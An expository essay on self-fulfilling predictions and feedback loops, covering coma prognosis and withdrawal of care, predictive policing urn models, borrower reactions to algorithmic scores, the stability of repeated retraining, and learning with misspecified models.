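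The usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model. When refitted to the new radiotherapy data, the model predicts 60% and 20%, which matches what the centre observes. It is now well calibrated and has an AUC of 0.71, so it scores better on both measures than a model whose predictions are wrong for half the patients. Someone would have to check the old records to learn that fast-growing tumours used to have a 40% survival rate.

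### Coma after cardiac arrest

Among patients who remain in a coma after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest, predictions can affect who dies. Doctors run tests to estimate the damage to the brain. A positive test points to a poor outcome, such as death or a vegetative state, and doctors and families often agree to withdraw life support because of it. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) report in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that withdrawal is the major cause of death among these patients after the first 24 hours.

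When doctors withdraw life support after a positive test for a poor outcome, some of the patients would have died or never regained consciousness anyway. For others, the test may have been wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) calls the prediction "operative" if it changed only how the patient died and "transformative" if it turned a recovery into a death. Both cases leave the same record, a positive test followed by a death. There are rare exceptions, such as when a patient unexpectedly starts to breathe after doctors remove the ventilator.

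Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which checks whether the brain responds to electrical stimulation of a nerve. A positive result predicts a poor outcome, so the test would wrongly predict one for about 8 in 100 patients who could recover. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 comatose patients, of whom 300 would recover with continued treatment. The test is positive for 23 of those 300 and for 350 of the other 700. If doctors withdraw life support from all 373, they all die. The false positive rate then appears to be zero, because the hospital's records show no patient who tested positive and recovered.

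These deaths also distort the evaluation of other tests. A new test might correctly identify the 23 patients as likely to recover. If researchers keep its results from the doctors, which is normally good practice, the doctors will go by the old test and withdraw life support. The researchers will then count the new test's 23 correct predictions as errors, and it will score worse than the old test. If the doctors can see the new test's results, they may instead act on them and so make them come true. A review cited by Mertens and colleagues found that only 9 of 73 studies of such tests reported keeping the results from the treating physicians.

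The direct way to check a poor prognosis would be to continue treatment and wait. But that could leave patients in the condition they and their families most wanted to avoid, and Mertens and colleagues think the ethics of patient care often favour withdrawing treatment. The pneumonia researchers had ruled out a randomised trial on similar grounds.

The limited evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued anyway. Some recovered after positive results, even on the most reliable tests, so false positives do occur. Countries where doctors seldom withdraw life support could provide cleaner data. Mertens and colleagues are optimistic about collaborations with these countries, but warn that limited resources or weaker intensive care can also worsen outcomes in some of them, so a high death rate after a positive test would not necessarily show that the test was accurate. None of this gives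 a firm count of people who have died because of a mistaken prognosis.

Doctors do see the opposite mistake. When a test wrongly suggests recovery, treatment continues and the patient may survive with severe brain damage, which distresses everyone involved. Mertens and colleagues worry that seeing only this kind of mistake leads clinicians and researchers to make ever more pessimistic predictions.

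### Why success hides the mistake

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions differ from other predictions that affect their own subject because their mistakes go unnoticed. People usually discover that something is wrong with a prediction when it fails to come true. Because a self-fulfilling prediction comes true, people get no error signal and don't look for the mistake.

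They illustrate the argument with police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. The officers record more crime there because more of them are looking, and after a month she is pleased with the forecasts. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts, and patrols every area as heavily as before. She finds that the hotspots have no more crime than anywhere else and starts asking questions. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Her officers record less crime there, so she also notices that the forecasts are wrong.

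All three captains receive equally worthless forecasts, and the one who relies on them most has the least reason to doubt them. King and Mertens add that her confidence will probably grow, so that she relies on the forecasts even more the next month. This happens without any retraining, because the change is in how much she trusts the forecasts. The waiter in Einhorn and Hogarth's example falls into the same trap, but the captain's belief comes from software, which may serve many police forces at once.

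If extra patrols mostly deter crime, and someone measures crime independently of the patrols, the hotspots turn out quiet and the first captain also gets an error signal. The argument also works best for predictions that are simply right or wrong, such as "hotspot" or "poor outcome". Acting on a probability can push the outcome past the forecast, as when 40% survival became 20%, and anyone who checks calibration can then see the error. That check reveals little when applied to a near-certain coma prognosis or a count of how many predicted hotspots came true.

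King and Mertens also describe a real experiment with random predictions. In a study published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make great intellectual gains. They had actually chosen these pupils at random, about a fifth of the school. Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. The labels contained no information about the pupils, so the hypothesised explanation is that the teachers treated the chosen pupils differently. Psychologists have argued ever since about how large such effects are. But a school that trusted the test and checked it against later results would have concluded that it worked.

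### When people learn their own scores

In these examples, the prediction affects the result through a doctor, a police officer or a teacher. People also react directly to predictions about themselves. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, measured this with 566 people who played borrowers in an online game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and either keeps them or gives them to the borrower, in which case they triple to 30. The borrower then decides how much, if any, to pay back.

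In the main version, borrowers learned that a machine-learning model had used their questionnaire answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, and that the investor had seen the prediction. Before finding out which prediction they had received, they stated how much they would repay if it was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable. In other versions, the investor had not seen the prediction, or the prediction came from a rule based on human experts' judgement. Borrowers who were not told of any prediction repaid 12.15 units on average.

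| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Repaid after a favourable prediction | Repaid after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Repayments generally moved towards the prediction. Unfavourable scores from the algorithm moved them further than favourable ones, but unfavourable predictions from human experts barely changed repayments if the investor had seen them. Bauer and Gill propose two reasons why borrowers followed the algorithm's scores. Borrowers may anchor on the score, taking it as a reference point for what is normal. They may also infer that an investor who hands over money despite a bad score doesn't expect much back, which gives them an excuse to be selfish. Borrowers' guesses fit this second explanation,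 since they thought such an investor expected only 5.79 units, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. They guessed nearly as low when the investor had overridden human experts, yet still repaid about 12 units, perhaps because they saw overriding an expert as a real act of trust. Bauer and Gill do not regard the evidence for these explanations as conclusive.

The effect appeared mainly where the score was wrong. People whose questionnaire answers suggested that they repay favours repaid 9.49 units when the algorithm predicted they would be selfish, compared with 13.73 for similar people who heard no prediction. People with the opposite tendency repaid 12.46 units after a favourable prediction, compared with 9.41 without one. Scores that matched a person's tendency made no significant difference. The same algorithm was 19.4% more accurate when borrowers knew that the investor had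 seen its score than in the version without disclosure, so an audit of its predictions would have overstated its ability to predict behaviour.

The stakes were small. A unit was worth ten cents, so the largest average shift from the baseline was about 30 cents for borrowers as a whole and about 42 cents for those wrongly predicted to be selfish. Strangers played the game once, with no contract and no reputation to protect. Bauer and Gill also inferred each person's tendency from a single survey question, which correctly classified 63.4% of borrowers in the baseline. They expect the size of the effect to vary with how free people are to change their behaviour. Someone who defaults on a real loan faces consequences that these borrowers did not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can drift towards a mistaken score than of how far they would drift outside the laboratory.

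### When nobody has a plan for the prediction

Predictions can also have little effect, if people ignore them or don't know what to do with them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the risk of dropping out. The state's education department said the predictions could lead to interventions that keep pupils in school. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools received no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did in response.

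If a school receives a pupil's score and changes nothing, the feedback loop stops at its third step. The score can then stay as accurate as before, neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating, but the pupil doesn't benefit from it. This is the classroom counterpart of Theorem 10, and a reason not to assume that every deployed model changes what it predicts.

*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems in schools can reduce chronic absenteeism and course failure. If a system does this, fewer of the pupils it flags will fail than it predicted, so it will look less accurate. When a pupil with a high risk score went on to graduate, the model may have overestimated the risk, or a teacher may have seen the warning and stepped in. Without records of what schools did, Wisconsin could not tell which had happened for any individual pupil.

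## How retraining reinforces, shrinks or reverses the error

Suppose the invented school refits its model every summer on the results of the year that has just ended, with group still the only input. What happens next depends on how the tutors respond to the forecasts. Let them follow a simple rule:

share of the group helped = 0.6 + g × (prediction − 0.68)

The 0.6 is the share of all pupils whom tutors helped last year, 0.68 is last year's overall pass rate, and g is how strongly tutors react to the forecast. The share of a group's pupils who get help can't go below 0 or above 1. If g is 2, tutors help 80% of the pupils in a group whose forecast is 10 points above 68%, instead of 60%. If g is negative, tutors favour the group with the worse forecast.

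A group's pass rate is 0.5 + 0.3 × the share helped. Putting the tutors' rule into this gives

pass rate = 0.68 + 0.3g × (prediction − 0.68)

so each year a group's distance from 68% is 0.3g times what it was the year before, and the gap between the groups changes by the same factor. This factor is the loop gain, the number by which an error in one round of predictions is multiplied in the next. The error here is the whole gap, since the pupils in A and B are alike. The gain is the effect of help (0.3) multiplied by the effect of forecasts on help (g), so a strong treatment that nobody reallocates has no gain, and neither does a useless treatment that everybody reallocates.

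The table shows the gap in percentage points, which is negative when B is ahead. The last column uses a different rule, in which tutors help every pupil whose forecast is below 70% and nobody else.

| Year | g = 2 (gain 0.6) | g = 4 (gain 1.2) | g = −2 (gain −0.6) | Help only below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any forecasts | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 14.4 | −7.2 | −30 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 30 |
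| 3 | 2.6 | 20.7 | −2.6 | −30 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 24.4 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Eventually | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | alternates |

When g = 2, the gap fades even though the tutors favour the group that looks stronger. This is because they no longer help whoever is nearest, and the forecasts pass on only 60% of the gap each year.

With g = 4 the gap grows until the tutors are helping everyone in A and nobody in B. The model then correctly predicts pass rates of 80% for A and 50% for B. Its AUC has risen from 0.57 to 0.66, although the pupils themselves differ no more than before. Fewer of them pass, 1,300 instead of 1,360, because the share of B's pupils getting help kept falling after everyone in A already had it. If the tutors' office had been nearer to B's classrooms, everyone in B would have ended up with help and nobody in A.

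A negative gain reverses the gap. With g = −2, help goes to B, B overtakes A, and the next year help goes back to A by a smaller margin. The 70% rule also reverses the gap, but without shrinking it. Every B pupil gets a tutor because B's forecast is 62%, and no A pupil does because A's is 74%, so B passes at 80% and A at 50%. The refitted model predicts the same rates for the following year, but the tutors switch to A, so the forecasts are wrong for both groups. The model has an AUC of 0.66 on held-out pupils from the year it was fitted to, but 0.34, worse than guessing, in the year the school uses it.

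### Stable models can be bad ones

The general theory of such loops dates from *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. The theory treats people's reactions as a function, the distribution map, which takes a model's parameters θ and returns the data D(θ) that appear once the model is deployed. In the school, θ is the pair of forecasts and D(θ) is the next year's exam results.

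Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss, or prediction error, of model θ on data D. Two kinds of model are of interest:

- A stable point is a model θ that has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ′)) when θ′ is that same model. Retraining on the data it causes returns the same model.
- An optimal point is a model with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all, where each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself cause.

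Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general, and that a system can have several stable points. They also explain that the literature offers more on stability because checking that a model is stable takes one deployment and one refit, while checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would have responded to every other model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever the starting model, if

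ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and the smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. When γ is high, a small shift in the data doesn't move the refitted model far. In the tutoring example with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, and ε is 0.3|g|, the shift in a group's results per unit of change in its forecast. The condition becomes 0.3|g| < 1, which means the loop gain must lie between −1 and 1.

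With g = 4 the condition fails, and the school has more than one stable point. Forecasts of 68% for both groups would still reproduce themselves, but even a tiny difference between the groups would start to grow. Forecasts of 80% and 50% also reproduce themselves, and they are stable under small disturbances. The 70% rule has no stable point, because any forecast below 70% leads to 80% and any other forecast leads to 50%.

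A model can be stable without serving the pupils' interests, and accuracy is a poor guide to those interests too. The mean squared error is 0.218 when both groups pass at 68% and 0.205 when one passes at 80% and the other at 50%, so the runaway model is more accurate by this measure. The optimal model under g = 4 predicts 80% for everyone, so the tutors help everyone and the error falls to 0.16. That happens to be good for the pupils. But if help raised the pass rate from 20% to 50%, the most accurate policy would be to help nobody, because results are easier to predict when 80% of pupils fail than when half do.

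### Retraining on a sample that has reacted

Most of this theory assumes that the developer sees the whole population's reaction or draws a fresh sample from it each time. But a school district might try a model in a few schools, refit it there for several years, and then extend it to the rest. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well such a model can work on people outside the trial. They prove upper limits on its error when the sample reacts to the predictions, when the population does, and when both do.

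If only the sample reacts, the limit has a part that comes from ordinary sampling error and a part that comes from the reactions. The second part grows with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change after a deployment, and it contains the factor

(r^(T−1) − 1) / (r − 1), where r = ε(1 + L)

T is the number of times the developers have fitted the model, and L is how strongly a fitted model responds to changes in its data. The product r is similar to the loop gain. The factor is zero for the first fit. After ten fits, it is about 2.5 if r is 0.6 and about 21 if r is 1.2. The factor grows exponentially with T whenever r exceeds 1.

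A larger sample reduces the sampling error, but the limit on the model's error approaches zero only if the share of people who react also approaches zero. The guarantee for other areas therefore weakens as a programme helps more people in its trial area. Rodemann and colleagues also show that the first model, fitted before anybody reacted, has the tightest limit of the series. They suggest using that model on new people and keeping the later samples to estimate how strongly people react.

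German employment records illustrate the limits. Job centres give training to people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed, and the training may then help them find work. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded fact that had changed two weeks later. For a model refitted at that point, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that the error on the population exceeds the error on the sample by at most 0.30, of which 0.29 comes from the 3% of people whose data changed. This guarantee is loose, because the error is measured in logarithmic loss, on which a forecast of 50% for everybody scores 0.69.

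The guarantees are loose partly by design, because the proofs assume very little about how people react. In the worst case they allow, people in the sample do what the model predicts while people in the wider population do the opposite. For example, drivers in a trial city would all follow a navigation app while drivers elsewhere did the reverse. The first model has the best guarantee, but it may not make the best predictions, especially if the world has changed for unrelated reasons since the model was fitted.

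### Refitting a hospital risk score

In medicine the loop gain is often negative, because doctors intervene most on the patients with the worst forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a readmission warning that prompts follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. The gain is positive when a bad forecast leads doctors to withdraw treatment, as with the coma patients.

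*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the negative case with a story about flu vaccination. A risk score fitted to an unvaccinated population shows that flu is dangerous, so a country vaccinates widely. A score refitted after the campaign shows little danger, and someone who takes it at face value might stop vaccinating.

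In Liley and colleagues' model, a hospital refits its score in every period and drops the old one. Each patient has inputs that nobody can change, such as age, inputs that doctors can change, such as medication, and further characteristics that the score does not include. A higher score always leads to a larger intervention, and an intervention always lowers risk. The next period's score is h(z), the risk that results when doctors see the current score z, so the slope of h is negative. Liley and colleagues prove that exactly one score reproduces itself. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, successive scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at that score. If doctors' responses and their effects are both mild enough, the scores swing by less and less and converge.

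Scores can swing widely under one of the paper's intervention rules, which moves care from low-risk to high-risk patients and changes the log-odds of a bad outcome by 3 − 6 × score. Even if the hospital fits every model perfectly, a patient whose risk would be 73% without any scores gets successive scores of 73%, 40%, 83%, 28% and 91%, which end up alternating between about 96% and 15%. The scores of a patient who starts at 2% also swing, but they settle at about 14%, higher than at the start because care has moved to other patients. A hospital that monitored only the average change in its scores could easily miss the patients whose scores never settle.

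Refitting can also make a better model look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated this with the same intervention rule. The first model was a crude one that split people into two halves. In one run, it gave everyone in the riskier half a 73% risk and everyone else 20%. The second model was a logistic regression with exactly the right form for the true risks. The figures below are the average distance between predicted and true probability.

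| Model and setting | Average error |
|---|---|
| Crude first model, no interventions | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression, no interventions | 0.056 |
| Logistic regression, fitted while doctors act on the crude model | 0.197 |

The better model has less than half the crude model's error when there are no interventions, but it has more error than the crude model once doctors have acted on the crude model's predictions. They had lowered the risk of people just above the dividing line and let it rise for people just below it. Risk then no longer rose steadily with the inputs, and a logistic regression can only represent a steady rise. A hospital comparing 0.197 with 0.124 would probably keep the crude model. Liley and colleagues recommend comparing models fitted to data from the same period, which would show whether the model or the interventions had caused the worse result.

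Using older data as well as the latest year's can reduce swings, but it does less to limit runaway errors. Suppose the school sets each new forecast halfway between the old forecast and the latest pass rate. With a gain of −1.2, the gap would reverse and grow every year without blending. Blending changes the multiplier to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size in one round. With a gain of 1.2, the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the gap still grows, but more slowly.

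In two other medical simulations, the feedback works in opposite directions, as the sign of the gain would suggest. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid and colleagues, 2023) used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston and varied how often doctors followed a model's warnings and how well their interventions worked. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it leaves unflagged) after a single retraining. Patients whom doctors saved from real danger enter the new data as survivors, so the signs of danger no longer separate survivors from deaths as well. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam and colleagues, 2020) examined a loop in which clinicians sometimes defer to a wrong prediction. The error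 then enters the labels for the next update, and the model gets worse by learning from it.

These results all come from simulations, and the size of the effects depends on assumptions about doctors that few hospitals could check. Real records are harder to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for just over four years. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years and may have drifted downwards in the last year. They note that this could mean better care or a less accurate model. Refitting would be right if the model had become less accurate, but if care had improved, refitting would build that improvement into the forecasts and assume that it continues. Davis and colleagues say the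 field still needs updating methods that can handle the effects of interventions.

### Sending police where police found crime

In predictive policing, predictions can affect what police record without affecting crime itself, as with the captain who sent extra officers to random hotspots. A feedback loop forms when the software uses what officers find to choose the next patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crime in area A and black balls for recorded crime in area B. Each day a police department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The department aims to match each area's share of patrols to its share of crime.

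Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The urn should settle at half red and half black, but it settles at a random proportion, with probabilities that depend on the starting balls. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every proportion is equally likely. If 70% of the balls are red, on average 70% of new discoveries are red, so nothing pulls the proportion back towards half. In the terms of the tutoring example, the loop gain is exactly 1, so early chance imbalances neither grow nor shrink on average.

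If the crime rates differ at all, the urn goes to an extreme. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. When x is A's share of the balls, A's expected share of new balls is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

which is less than x at every value between 0 and 1. The department starts with a small true difference and ends with the belief that all the crime is in one place.

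The proof describes the urn's long-run state, which can take a very long time to reach. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and grows at the average rate, B holds two-thirds of the balls only after about three million patrols. Real systems move faster, partly because they discard old data. PredPol, a commercial system the Los Angeles police used, treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks, so it gives recent incidents more weight. With less old data to outweigh it, each new discovery has a larger effect on where the next patrol goes.

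Ensign and colleagues therefore ran a version of the urn model in which every ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled. The area with the most police records had 609 past incidents, while another, chosen at random, had 7. Estimates of drug use from health surveys put the actual rates at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should get 61% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100%.

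Police also hear about crime from residents, whose reports do not depend on where officers go. Giving these reports the same weight as crimes officers discover greatly reduces the error. With the Oakland rates, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 66% of patrols, when the correct share is 61%. When the comparison is with the second-busiest area, it gives about 60%, when the correct share is 57%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some distortion remains. The improvement also depends on their assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

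"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how heavily police patrol an area. If area A gets 90% of the patrols and area B gets 10%, the department ignores 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If x is A's share of patrols and λA and λB are the crime rates, the remaining discoveries arrive at a rate of x × λA × (1 − x) from A and (1 − x) × λB × x from B. The patrol shares cancel, so the ratio of remaining discoveries in A to those in B is λA to λB. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

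The fix needs no access to the software's workings, since it only filters what goes in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on an implementation of PredPol that retrained daily on the previous 180 days, in 300 simulated year-long runs. Without the filter, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With it, they moved around the correct share but were still noisy. Some of the noise is inherent to the method because the filter throws away data. When patrols are split 90–10 between two areas with equal crime, it discards 82% of all discoveries. The filter also can't recover anything from an area that police never visit, and it fails if officers are quicker to record an offence in one neighbourhood than in another, because it corrects only for the difference in patrol shares.

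### Errors that stay small or fade

The urn runs to an extreme because every discovery can increase the next day's patrols until one area has them all. Other reinforcing loops stop much earlier. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users that recommends an item to anyone whose predicted interest is above 0.5. In their outcome loop, recommending the item raises a user's chance of clicking by 20%, and not recommending it lowers that chance by 20%. The model starts out unbiased. After about 10,000 rounds of retraining, it overestimates the keener group's real interest by about 0.2 and underestimates the other group's by about the same amount. The error is permanent, but it can't exceed the effect that a recommendation has on a click.

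In another of their simulations, the loop removed an error. The platform began by underrating one group's interest by 0.2 because its record of their past clicks was misleading. New clicks on its recommendations corrected the record, and the bias was gone after 50,000 rounds. The important difference is that these recommendations revealed what users wanted without changing it.

Evidence from a real market also suggests that feedback doesn't always make errors grow. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated estimate of each home's value, which buyers and sellers can see, and updates it using the prices they then ask and agree. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (2022), by the economists Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu, measured each link in this loop using changes to Zillow's algorithm, which moved the estimates for reasons unrelated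 to the homes. Asking and selling prices responded significantly to the estimate, and the estimates for a home and its neighbours responded quickly to a listing or a sale. But at every link, an extra dollar at one stage added less than a dollar at the next.

An error passed along such a chain shrinks quickly. If, to use invented figures, half of an error in the estimate reached the asking price, 80% of that reached the selling price and 60% of that returned to the estimate, the loop gain would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. About 6% of the error would remain after two rounds. The economists found that disturbances were short-lived in their simulations, and that the initial disturbance to the market in March 2020, when the United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19, faded within a few months.

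House prices may be a favourable case for correcting errors. Buyers inspect the home, compare it with others and risk their own money, so they have reason to resist a wrong estimate, and almost every sale produces a public price. A pupil without a tutor or a patient without treatment has no similar way to resist a wrong prediction.

The Zillow result also concerns one-time disturbances. If something keeps reintroducing the error, a gain below one does not remove it. Suppose the tutors' office stays next to A's classrooms, so that convenience alone gives A 40 points more help every year, and the tutors also respond to the forecasts with g = 1. The loop gain is only 0.3, but each year's gap is 12 points plus 0.3 times the previous year's gap. The gap rises from 12 points to 15.6, then 16.7, and settles at 12 / (1 − 0.3), or about 17 points.

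## How a learner with a wrong fixed assumption misreads its results

In the last tutoring example, the loop gain was only 0.3, but the gap never closed because the position of the tutors' office reopened it every year. A false assumption can have the same effect if the learner never revises it. The school's model makes such an assumption by treating the pupils in each group as interchangeable, since group is its only input. No pair of pass rates could make it represent a school where some pupils have tutors and others don't. Statisticians call a model misspecified if it cannot represent the true process with any parameter values. Economists have worked out what happens when people learn with a misspecified model of their own situation and act on what they learn, and several have tested the theory in experiments.

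### Blaming the team

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, analyse a person whose results depend on their ability, an outside condition that nobody observes directly, and an action whose best choice depends on that condition. The person overrates their ability and is certain of that estimate. They otherwise learn sensibly, starting with reasonable beliefs about the condition, updating them correctly after each result, and choosing whatever action looks best at the time.

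A manager who overestimates her own ability has to decide how much work to delegate. Her results fall short of what she expected. Since she doesn't doubt her own ability, she concludes that her team is weak and delegates less than she should. Her results get worse, and she takes this as further evidence against the team.

One of the paper's main examples has this form, here with an invented figure of 0.2 for the cost of a mismatch:

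output = ability + condition − 0.2 × (action − condition)²

For the manager, the condition is the team's talent and the action is how much she delegates. Suppose her true ability and the team's true talent are both 0, so the best action is also 0, but she believes her ability is 1.

Suppose first that company policy fixes delegation at 0, the correct level. Output averages 0, and she has to explain why it isn't 1. She concludes that the team's talent is −0.85, the only value that fits, and attributes the remaining 0.15 to the policy, which she thinks gives such a weak team too much to do. Her wrong belief does no harm because she can't act on it.

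Now let her choose how much to delegate, and let each round last long enough for luck to average out.

| Round | Action | Average output | Team talent that fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 2 | −0.85 | −0.15 | −1.13 |
| 3 | −1.13 | −0.26 | −1.25 |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Eventually | −1.38 | −0.38 | −1.38 |

Being free to act on what she learns makes her belief less accurate and lowers output by 0.38. Near the end, each round shrinks the belief's distance from −1.38 to a little over half of what it was, so the loop gain is a little over 0.5 and the belief converges. It settles at a wrong value because the overrated ability pushes it down again in every round.

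The table fits each belief only to the latest round, a simplification Heidhues and colleagues also use when explaining the process. Their proof covers a learner who uses all past results. Her belief still converges to the same stable point with probability 1, provided output doesn't respond too sharply to any of its causes. They also require that an extra unit of mismatch always lower output by less than one unit, which is true of the formula for mismatches below 2.5.

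A bigger penalty for the wrong action makes the manager underrate her team more and lose more output. If the 0.2 in the formula is changed to 0.1, she ends up underrating the team by 1.13 and losing 0.13 in output. If it is changed to 0.24, she underrates the team by 1.67 and loses 0.67. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally under their conditions. When mistakes reduce output more, acting on her belief does more damage, and she needs a gloomier view of the team to explain it.

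A manager who underrates herself by 1 fares better than an overconfident one. Her first results are better than she expected, so she overrates the team by 1.38. She then delegates too much, output falls, and she lowers her estimate of the team. Over the next rounds her overestimate is 0.71, 0.91 and 0.84, and it settles at 0.85, with a loss of 0.15. In this version of the model, her loss cannot exceed the amount by which she underrates herself, while an overconfident manager's loss can be any multiple of her overconfidence.

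The paper offers what it calls casual evidence from the real world, such as a pattern management researchers named the set-up-to-fail syndrome. When a subordinate disappoints, the boss tightens control and assigns duller work, and the subordinate then loses motivation and does worse.

### When the mistake does no damage

The damage depends on how the best action varies with ability and with the condition. Heidhues and colleagues show that learning is self-defeating if the best action is higher when the condition is better but not when ability is greater. Delegation fits this case because managers should delegate more when their team is more talented and less when they themselves are. Much fine-tuning of public policy also fits, since the right policy depends on the state of the country and hardly at all on the politician's skill.

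If greater ability also calls for a higher action, overconfidence makes the first action too high, and growing pessimism about the condition then lowers it. This may improve results, but if the best action is much more sensitive to the condition than to ability, the action falls too far and the same spiral starts.

The errors cancel exactly when results depend on ability and the condition only through one combined quantity. Suppose the manager chooses how hard to work, and output depends on her effort and the team's total ability, including her own. She overrates herself by 1 and comes to underrate the others by 1, so her estimate of the total is correct, and so is her effort. She could never learn from data how the total divides between herself and the others, but she doesn't need to know that to choose her effort.

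### Beliefs and actions that confirm each other

The manager's final position is an example of a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2016) introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. For a single learner, it has two conditions:

- The action is the best one, given the belief.
- The belief is the best available fit to the data that the action produces.

The best available fit is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If Q(y | e) is the true probability of result y under action e, and Q_θ(y | e) is the probability that the learner's model gives it with parameters θ, the divergence is

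K(e, θ) = Σ_y Q(y | e) × log[Q(y | e) / Q_θ(y | e)]

The divergence between the two distributions is zero only when they match. A misspecified model may have no θ that matches the truth under every action, so the best θ depends on e. If people change what they do, the same model fitted in the same way gives a different answer, even though the world hasn't changed.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle down. Heidhues and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a misspecified learner's beliefs never converge. The tutors who helped every pupil with a forecast below 70% were in a similar position.

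An example in Esponda and Pouzo shows how an action with no effect can seem to have one because of when it is chosen. An instructor watches a student perform, offers praise or criticism, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nothing the instructor says affects them. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus the effect of what they said, plus luck. A bad performance usually precedes a better one, and a good performance a worse one, because extreme results are rare. Criticism after a bad performance therefore seems to help, and praise after a good one seems to do harm.

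Suppose praise and criticism have no effect on performance, and the instructor incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback equal to twice the distance of the student's performance from the average. An instructor who starts out honest, criticising only below-average performances, finds that students improve by 0.8 after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise. Criticism then seems worth 1.6 more than praise, so the instructor begins to criticise students who did slightly better than average as well. This changes who receives praise and therefore how well praise appears to work. The process ends with the instructor criticising about 81% of students and believing that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43.

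### Why unlimited data may not help

At the manager's stable point, she expects an average output of −0.38 and gets it. She can also calculate how much luck there must have been in each past result. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, with an infinite amount of data, the luck she infers has exactly the distribution she expects. They regard this check as far stricter than anything a real person would try.

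She passes because her actions have converged too. If she went back to delegating at level 0 for a while, her model would predict an output of −0.76 and she would get 0. She could even work out her own ability and the team's talent separately from the average results at two levels of delegation, if she were willing to treat her ability as unknown. But given what she believes, level 0 looks like a waste of output. Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter had the same reason not to serve promising customers badly.

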